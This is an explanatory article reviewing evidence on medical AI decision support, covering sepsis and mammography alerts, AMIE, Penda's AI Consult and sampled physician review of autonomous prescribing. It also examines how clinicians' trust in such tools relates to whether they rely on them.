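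Of these systems, CONCERN, which informs the whole team, has the strongest evidence on patient outcomes. It produces an hourly risk score from nurses' behaviour, such as how often they check on a patient, according to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Nurses tend to check more often on patients they are uneasy about, and the score lets doctors see that concern. In a randomised trial across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, NEJM Journal Watch reports. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial tested the system as a whole, so the benefit could come from the nurses' information, from who saw it, or from both.

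A correct alert can come too late to be useful. In *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, which covered 7,084 emergency patients, 22% of alerts fired after a clinician had already ordered antibiotics. The alert did not shorten the time to antibiotic orders.

Agreeing with an alert doesn't guarantee complete treatment either. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024) enrolled patients only after a clinician had accepted a sepsis alert. In alternate weeks, software checked each patient's care and paged the clinician only if something was missing. These pages were easier to act on than a bare warning because they concerned a specific gap in care for a patient the clinician already suspected of having sepsis. The share of patients with complete orders rose from 21.1% to 29.6%, so most still did not get the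 full set, and mortality did not change.

### Do more accurate alerts change care?

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients. Giving the software more information can avoid this trade-off. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, originally used measurements such as vital signs and blood results. Shashikumar and colleagues added an LLM that reads the clinical notes when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain middle range. In that range, the alert fires only if severe sepsis ranks among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In past cases, this raised the share of alerts that were correct from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of sepsis cases caught barely changed (72.9% to 72.1%). A 20-bed unit would get about four false alarms a day instead of 18.

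Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the remaining false alarms and agreed that there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection in 31. Responding to those alerts would not have been a waste of time, although the patients did not meet the definition of sepsis.

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) compared alerts in two emergency departments before and after the model was added. The share that clinicians dismissed with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, but the time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The number of alerts rose from 127 a month to about 247, so the comparison can't show what happens when clinicians receive fewer. The results suggest that clinicians can find alerts more credible without treating patients any sooner.

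Other results are more encouraging. Brooks reports that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 17% after San Diego introduced the original COMPOSER, but the period before its introduction included several waves of Covid-19. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* cites a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without one. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured any effect on care or patients.

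In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a system for general wards raised 2,906 alerts in 35,627 admissions, and clinicians acted on 48.4% of the alerts within 24 hours. Patients whose alerts were acted on had fewer cardiac arrests than patients whose alerts were not. But as with TREWS, clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the comparison does not show that acting on them prevented arrests. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the published plan for a trial that avoids this problem by randomising when each group of wards starts using such an alert.

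## Which division of work leaves the clinician real oversight?

Some medical AI systems only alert the clinician, who still handles the whole case. Others take over part of the case, such as reading the easy scans or interviewing the patient, which changes what the clinician sees and therefore which errors the clinician can catch.

| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | Errors that are hardest to catch |
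| --- | --- | --- |
| AI beside the reader | The case and the AI's marks or scores together | Problems the AI left unmarked |
| AI as second reader | The case alone, with another clinician settling disagreements | Errors that the clinician and the AI both make |
| AI sorts cases by risk | Every case, but with fewer readers for low-risk ones | Disease in cases with a low score |
| AI decides some cases alone | Only the cases the AI passes on | Any error in the other cases |
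| AI works first, clinician approves | A record of the AI's work and a finished draft | Questions the AI never asked |
| AI checks in the background | The case, then a warning if the AI finds a problem | Errors the AI also misses |

Most experiments on overreliance used the first arrangement, in which the clinician sees the AI's answer to a case and has to settle any disagreement. Medical AI researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue for more separate roles in radiology, with the AI and the radiologist each doing their own part of the work. Separate roles stop the AI's answer from anchoring the radiologist, but they can also leave nobody looking for errors in the AI's part.

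### One radiologist or two

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on these arrangements because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. An AI can take over some of these readings while a human still reads each woman's mammogram.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports that older computer-aided detection software, which worked alongside the reader, did well in experiments but in practice led to more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times without finding more cancers.

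The MASAI trial in Sweden used a newer AI mainly to sort scans. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers detected. If standard screening means two readings per woman, a 44% cut implies that about 88% of the women in the AI group had only one.

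Screening can find more cancers without improving, since some of them would never have caused harm. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after screening has missed them. This was the main outcome of *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). HealthDay (2026) reports that among 105,934 randomised women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading.

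Those rates amount to roughly 82 cancers versus 93. ecancer presents the difference as a 12% reduction, but the trial tested whether AI-supported screening was acceptably close to double reading, and a gap of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group than in the control group, where screening caught 73.8% of cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both, according to epocrates.

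The women with low risk scores matter most for oversight. The AI never closed their cases alone, but only one radiologist read each scan, with no colleague to catch a mistake. That radiologist probably knew that the AI had given the scan a low score. Interval cancers did not become more common, as they should have if this arrangement had made radiologists much less careful. But there could still have been some extra misses among low-risk scans that the overall rate doesn't show, because they were offset by fewer misses among the others.

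Using the AI as a second reader keeps the first radiologist's opinion independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the British National Health Service. Of all cancers, including those that appeared during 39 months of follow-up, the AI caught 54% and the first human reader caught 44%. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%.

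The study then ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the AI flagged a scan. A radiologist reading one mammogram at a time would have been unlikely to notice this shift, because it shows up only across many scans.

### A warning after the radiologist has answered

In the German PRAIM study, the AI checked radiologists' work and sorted their scans. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose, scan by scan, whether to use a viewer with AI. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the viewer.

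The viewer tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist read the most suspicious scans without a mark or score. If they called one of these unsuspicious, the software's "safety net" showed a warning, pointed to the suspicious region and prompted them to reconsider.

Radiologists saw this warning in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, fewer than 1%. They accepted 1,077 of the warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to one for every 11 warnings shown and 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. The other radiologist would have caught some of the 204 anyway, but the 1,156 rejected warnings may have flagged cancers that nobody had yet found.

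The safety net helps oversight because the radiologist forms an opinion before the warning appears, and the warning can only add suspicion. A wrong warning can cause an unnecessary recall, but it can't lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer they have seen. Radiologists also took the warnings seriously, spending a median of 99 seconds on scans with a warning, compared with 30 seconds on scans that the AI had put in neither category.

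Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group. These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose when to use the AI and used it more often for scans it had tagged normal. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. About 60% of the adjusted increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous.

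### What does reading the "normal" scans add?

PRAIM also offers rare evidence on whether seeing an AI rate a scan as normal makes clinicians miss more. The AI rated every scan, but radiologists who used their ordinary software did not see its rating. Among scans the AI rated normal, those where at least one radiologist used the AI viewer can therefore be compared with those where neither did.

| Scans the AI rated normal | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
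| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 100,000 | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists found cancer a little over half as often when the tag was visible as when it was hidden. That would be expected if a "normal" tag made them search less, as Taib's readers may have done when the tool left a cancer unmarked. But the last row is based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists may have chosen the AI viewer for different kinds of scans. They also recalled slightly more women with the tag visible, which doesn't suggest careless reading. The comparison is a reason to study these tags further, but it is too weak to show that they cause harm.

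In the same data, the radiologists' check of these scans achieved little. They found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged scans, and their readings led to 1,885 recalls of women without a cancer diagnosis. At the average of 39 seconds per scan, even reading each one once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had closed all these cases without a human reading. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. These figures cannot include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. If a software update or a new scanner made the tags less reliable, nobody would be reading the tagged scans to notice. A programme that adopted this design would therefore need to keep sending some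 of the "normal" scans to radiologists.

### Approving the AI's work afterwards

When an AI talks to patients, the clinician may see the case only after the AI has gathered the facts and drafted a plan. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is the best-studied example. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, AMIE interviewed patients by text but was not allowed to give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checked every message for such advice before it was sent.

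AMIE then wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A physician reviewed these on one screen, beside the transcript, and could edit any part of the note. Nothing in the plan reached the patient until the physician approved the message or chose to arrange a follow-up consultation.

This design meets several conditions for oversight, since the physician has the source at hand, can review it at a convenient time and can stop a bad plan before it takes effect. In a test of the design, patient actors played each of 60 cases three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done each interview.

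| Who interviewed the patient and wrote the draft | Leading diagnosis right | Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMIE | 82% | 7% |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 63% | 17% |
| Early-career physician | 53% | 20% |

*An AI model judged whether the leading diagnosis was right. Physicians rated the effect of the edits.*

The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four cases and made them worse in 13. This fits the break-even calculation, since AMIE's drafts were better to begin with. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, which may have lowered some of the ratings without harming a patient. Still, independent physicians judged that in most cases the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately.

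A transcript also has limits as evidence. AMIE asked about 64% of the "red flag" symptoms that examiners considered important, which was more than either human group did but left out over a third. When AMIE didn't ask about a symptom, the reviewer can't find the answer in the transcript and has to notice the gap and arrange a follow-up consultation. But reviewers approved the message in 93% of AMIE's cases.

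Review took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The researchers acknowledge that the test probably underestimates clinicians, who don't normally work this way.

With real patients, Google and its partners used much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed at risk of harm. None of the physicians needed to do so. They also spoke to each patient afterwards to correct any errors, so AMIE could have made mistakes that didn't lead to a stop.

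Even with no stops in a hundred conversations, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancy. Live supervision gives a physician the best chance to intervene, but it takes up their time for the whole conversation.

AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The clinician who saw the patient had received this list beforehand, which may have influenced the diagnosis in the chart. Blinded evaluators rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as the clinicians', but found its plans less practical and less cost-effective. A clinician who knows the patient and the local services could presumably contribute most to the plan, and reviewing it might be a better use of their time than reviewing the list of diagnoses.

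### An AI that checks the clinician

AI Consult reverses these roles by having the AI review the clinician's work. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built the tool for clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of study and a one-year internship. It uses the LLM GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the officer writes it.

The colour of the tool's response determines how much it interrupts the officer. Green produces a tick, yellow a bell that the officer may ignore, and red a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that officers used an earlier version, which gave feedback only when they asked for it, in about 60% of visits.

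Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore moved the check to when the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis. The officer can then correct an error with less awkwardness and in less time.

Penda and OpenAI, which funded the work, compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. At first, these officers left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as officers who could not see the warnings. After Penda made the tool faster, coached officers and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, the share fell to 20%.

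Ranking officers this way rewards agreement with the AI, even when the AI is wrong. An officer who took a green tick as clearance would also miss many errors. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 21% of the records where the AI's last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46% where it was red, although they often disagreed about what counted as an error.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients whose clinical officers had been randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

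Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but neither result shows a clear effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Officers with the tool wrote better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, and consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

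In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

The main problem was therefore underreliance, even though the warnings were far more accurate than most sepsis alerts. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain the difference from Penda's coached rollout. A background check leaves the clinician in full control, so it can't help a patient whose clinician ignores it.

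An AI warning can help a great deal when the clinician responds to it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri would have sent home a child with a heart defect if AI Consult had not warned her. She instead referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

### When clinicians check only a sample

Some AI systems now act before any clinician has checked their output. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* points out that these systems need a different approach to safety than tools that a human checks, at least in theory. Utah had already allowed Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

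Physician oversight loosens in stages in Utah's pilot of an AI that issues initial prescriptions (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Each stage gives the physician less power over the individual case. Suppose 2% of the prescriptions are wrong. The first 100 would contain about two errors, which the physician could stop. The next 400 would contain about eight, and the physician might find these only after patients had started treatment. Once the physician checks only a sample, nobody sees most of the errors.

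The purpose of a sample is to reveal a problem with the system, and how well it does so depends on its size. If a share *e* of all cases contain errors, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If 2% of cases contain an error, a set of 20 cases has a 33% chance of including at least one, and a set of 150 has a 95% chance. The reviewer also has to recognise the error. In Biro's experiment with drafted messages, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and the last column shows how a similar miss rate would affect the results here.

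| Cases checked | Chance of finding an error if the reviewer spots all of them | If the reviewer spots one in three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 33% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 150 | 95% | 63% |
| 500 | Over 99% | 96% |

Finding one error doesn't show that the system has become worse. If a software update doubled the error rate from 2% to 4%, a weekly sample of 20 would include an error in 56% of weeks instead of 33%. A reviewer would need many weeks to tell the two rates apart, unless the company pooled the results and watched the trend. Rare errors are even harder to detect. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500 patients.

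Reviewers could find more errors by also checking the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest. They would still need a random sample, because the AI can be wrong even when its confidence is high and because only random cases give a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

For mild acne treatments, easier access to care may justify a few undetected errors. The same weekly checks would be much harder to defend for a drug that can cause serious harm between them.

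### Would the AI do better alone?

The arrangements so far assume that a clinician's involvement makes care safer. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors challenged this in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once an AI consistently outperforms physicians at a task, it does better alone than with a physician correcting it. They expect such systems to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

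Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding a human improved results when the human was better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better. The essay attributes the worse results partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

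Several results in this section fit the argument. Reviewers made AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better, Kenyan officers resisted advice that was mostly sound, and radiologists found very few cancers in scans that PRAIM's AI had rated normal. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, also found that clinicians with AI rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone. Clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from answering before they saw the output, so having them answer first is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

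The evidence that the AI is better to begin with is weaker, because it comes mostly from simulated cases. In one comparison cited in the essay, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes that such studies do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Newer models would probably do even better on the same cases, but that would not establish safety or effectiveness in real care either.

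Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that better performance on measurable tasks doesn't guarantee better care, citing the Kenyan trial, where notes and plans improved but treatment failure did not. This is a fair warning about what to measure. But the trial can't show whether patients would have done better if the AI had made the decisions, because the officers were free to ignore the AI and fully followed only a fifth of its red warnings.

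Other responses are based more on what people want from medicine. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop "as it is today" and asked whether people with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Patients' wishes matter, but they don't show which arrangement has the best results. Prasad, a physician who commented on doctors' angry response, considers the essay's central claim entirely possible.

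For LLMs, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. In a meta-analysis of the available studies, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone, which is consistent with the essay's argument. But factual error rates remained high, at about 26% to 36%, even as the quality of documentation improved. Errors that remain after a clinician's review are a sign of weak oversight, but removing the review would not correct them. The three studies that measured time found no overall saving, and the meta-analysis describes the evidence as highly uncertain.

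One of the essay's co-authors, Vinod Khosla, has investments in OpenAI and the AI healthcare company Curai Health, and another, Neal Khosla, is Curai's chief executive.

Even if the essay's prediction is right, its argument applies most directly to clinicians who can overrule an AI that outperforms them. It doesn't rule out a safety net like PRAIM's, in which the clinician decides first, or a team that watches for changes in an AI's performance across thousands of cases. Such a team would matter more for an autonomous system, because no clinician would be looking at each case.

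A direct test would randomly assign real patients to an AI alone or to clinicians working with the same AI, and compare their health afterwards. Neither MASAI nor the Kenyan trial had an AI-only group. Google's randomised study of AMIE with the healthcare provider Included Health was still under way in August 2026, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Medical Economics notes that current liability, regulatory and payment rules limit how far anyone can test an AI alone in live care.

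## What makes clinicians trust a system, and does trust predict reliance?

The Kenyan clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of AI Consult's red alerts, although an expert panel judged nearly all of the advice sound. Increasing clinicians' trust in such systems would help only if trust leads to reliance, and it would be safe only if the extra trust went to sound advice.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

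Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. In *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, nurses rated eight statements, such as "I would rely on AI without hesitation", from 1 to 5. The total score measures a nurse's general attitude to AI, so it can't show whether they trust one output more than another. To compare trust between outputs, researchers have to ask about each case. In *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, professionals watched a series of videos and judged after each one whether the risk of autism was low or high. They then rated their confidence in that judgement and their trust in the AI's decision on the same case.

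The nurses' statement about relying on AI is a prediction about behaviour, and many questionnaires mix attitudes and intentions in this way. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, which describes a questionnaire for lay users, also points out that most scales measure how trustworthy a system seems, although a person can find a tool untrustworthy and still decide to follow it.

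Reliance is easier to observe than trust, though researchers disagree about what to count. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Eighteen studies measured what clinicians did with the AI's advice. Of these, eight counted how often the clinician and the AI agreed, which includes cases where they would have agreed anyway, and seven measured how far clinicians changed their answers after seeing the advice. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

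*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 140 studies, found a similar gap. Fifty-seven studies measured trust, 41 by asking clinicians and 17 by observing behaviour. Only six measured whether trust matched the AI's competence. Yet 11 reported that it did, so at least five must have inferred this from something else, such as better diagnoses.

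Even with perfect measurements, trust and reliance could differ, because whether a clinician should follow an AI also depends on how reliable her own judgment is. If a nurse thinks an AI's diagnosis is 55% likely to be right and her own 40%, she has little trust in the AI, but following it is still her best option. A specialist who puts the AI at 85% and herself at 95% trusts it far more but should overrule it when they disagree. Trust can also fall gradually, say from 7 to 5 on a seven-point scale, without changing a clinician's decisions, because she has reason to stop following the AI only once she thinks her own judgment is more likely to be right.

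### The same X-ray advice under two labels

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues varied clinicians' trust in advice without changing the advice itself. They asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, and the advice was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI model and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing at expert level.

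For each X-ray, participants rated how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from AI. The other physicians' ratings showed no clear difference. But the label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses, and wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried.

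Radiologists also rated wrong advice about one point lower than correct advice, so they had some sense that it was worse. They still accepted about half of the wrong advice, while the other physicians accepted about 62%. These rates were calculated from the number of physicians who accepted both, one or neither of their two wrong suggestions.

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who accepted both wrong suggestions "susceptible", a group that included 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians. But two suggestions are too few to identify a type of person. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, which is close to the actual figures of 28% and 28%.

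The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect of the label on decisions. Accuracy can also stay the same when reliance changes, because a physician who distrusts the AI may reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a lower trust rating protects against errors.

### How trust moved over 21 cases

Clinicians who use a system regularly also learn from its past performance. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of this with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant worked through 21 short written cases, all with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong.

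Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The average of the three ratings was their trust score. They learned whether the AI had been right only after giving these ratings, and they gained ten points for a good decision or lost ten for a bad one.

Half of the participants saw one set of cases and half saw another, and the AI's first four recommendations were right in both sets. In the first set, average trust rose from 5.0 on the first case to 5.4 on the fourth, then dropped to 3.6 on the fifth, where the AI was wrong for the first time. In the second set, average trust on the fifth case was 3.5. Participants gave these ratings before they received feedback, so they must have been reacting to the case or the recommendation. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted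 the fifth recommendation.

After that, trust kept drifting down in the first set and ended at 3.2, while in the second it showed no overall trend and ended at 4.3. The AI was right equally often in both sets, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. The cases and the order of later errors differed, and participants in the second set had only 45 seconds per case.

Over all 21 cases, wrong recommendations scored 0.77 points lower than right ones (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04). Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and 84% of the right ones, if decisions they failed to make in time count as rejections, so they acted on their doubts to some extent. About 66% of their decisions were good, compared with 52% if they had rejected everything. But the break-even formula for oversight implies that people who catch half of the errors and reject 16% of the right answers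 improve on an AI only if it is right less than about 75% of the time.

This was a small study, and the researchers did not verify that the panel members were nurses or physicians. The AI was also wrong far more often than a usable product would be.

The pilot also tested whether initial attitudes predicted later trust. Participants who intended to use AI in their practice rated individual recommendations higher. General trust in AI did not detectably predict these ratings once the analysis accounted for intention to use it.

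Jackson and colleagues' review seems to show the opposite, since baseline attitudes were related to clinicians' acceptance of advice in ten of 11 studies. But those studies counted many things as attitudes, including clinicians' confidence in their own ability. Some inferred attitudes from whether clinicians accepted more advice from a human than from an AI, which is itself a measure of behaviour.

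The two findings are compatible if attitudes mainly affect how much advice a person accepts, rather than which advice. Suppose one clinician accepts 95% of right outputs and 75% of wrong ones, and another accepts 75% and 55%. Questionnaire scores might correctly predict that the first relies on the AI more, but they would not show that both clinicians accept right outputs 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

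### Accepting part of a recommendation

Choudhury's participants could only accept or reject, but treatment decisions usually have several parts. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use an AI that recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from past records, three of them with the AI's advice. The researchers chose cases where that advice departed from usual practice.

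Half of the clinicians "negotiated" with the advice, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or by changing a dose. One had no real objection to the recommended vasopressor but would have started with fluids and added the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. A hospital that compared the first order with the advice would record this as a rejection, although the patient might eventually get both treatments. Of the other 12, seven ignored the advice, three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of it.

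Here too, clinicians did not follow the AI more often when they rated it more useful. Their usefulness ratings were 0.8 points higher, on a seven-point scale, when a chart showed which measurements had influenced the AI. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with every display, compared with 33% without any advice. The displays always came in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain some of the higher ratings. A few clinicians who ignored the advice said that it had made them doubt their own plan, an effect that counting accepted recommendations would miss.

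A larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), measured whether partial acceptance leads to good decisions. The researchers gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatment plans. Five sepsis experts had rated every plan in advance. Depending on their group, physicians saw one recommended plan, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid.

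| | Decisions that matched a top-rated plan |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 47% |
| One recommended plan | 56% |
| Options to consider | 48% |
| Options to avoid | 43% |
| Always following the one recommended plan | 32% |

Physicians did not perform significantly better or worse with any of the three displays than without AI. Those shown one recommended plan did far better than if they had always followed it, but physicians without AI also did far better than that, so this result alone doesn't show that the advice helped.

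Physicians chose the AI's recommended plan in 27% of decisions when they saw it and 8% when they didn't. This increase was not measurably smaller when the plan was poor. With poor advice, they also seemed to choose plans one step away in either fluids or vasopressors more often (39% against 26%, though this could be chance). These nearby plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that discordant advice prompted physicians to reconsider the case and improve on the AI's plan.

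The results may also have a simpler explanation, which is that advice shifts every physician a step towards the recommended plan, whether that plan is good or bad. When the advice is good, many physicians are already close to the recommended plan, so the shift leads them to adopt it. When the advice is poor, most start further away, so they move close to the plan without adopting it. This could happen even if physicians did not recognise the advice as poor. Under either explanation, a study that recorded only whether physicians followed the advice would miss much of the AI's influence.

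### What clinicians say they need

Strong and colleagues found that trust or willingness to use AI rose in 28 of the 57 studies that measured trust. It tended to rise with clear explanations, feedback on the AI's performance, and visual or numerical outputs. Signals of the AI's confidence, among other features, helped clinicians match their trust to its competence.

Jackson and colleagues' review found more mixed results for explanations. Of ten studies that measured attitudes, explanations improved them in four, worsened them in three and made no difference in three. In two of these studies, trust fell when the AI explained wrong advice, so a fall can be a good result. In one study, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust, while in another, showing them the system's performance figures raised it.

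In interviews, clinicians often ask for proof that a system works locally. A cardiologist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said, "It needs to prove that it works safely in our patients". Trust also depends on who provides the system. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, found that patients and clinicians had high trust in institutions but low trust in commercial AI companies. For the people interviewed in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, trust depended partly on whether the output fitted the clinician's own judgement and whether colleagues already used the system.

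These reasons for trust are not equally good. Local test results are evidence of how often the AI is right for a hospital's own patients. A colleague's habits are weaker evidence. Agreement with a clinician's own judgement is a risky basis for trust, because the clinician will also trust the AI when it repeats their mistakes. One intensive care clinician in the 2023 sepsis study suggested that an AI could gain clinicians' trust by matching their decisions 95% of the time. Such an AI might save work but would rarely correct its user.

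*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports what 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta wanted from AI decision support. All rated transparency important or very important. Most also wanted a system that didn't disrupt their work (91%), agreed with clinical judgement (84%) and came with training (70%). The respondents were volunteers at one health system, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

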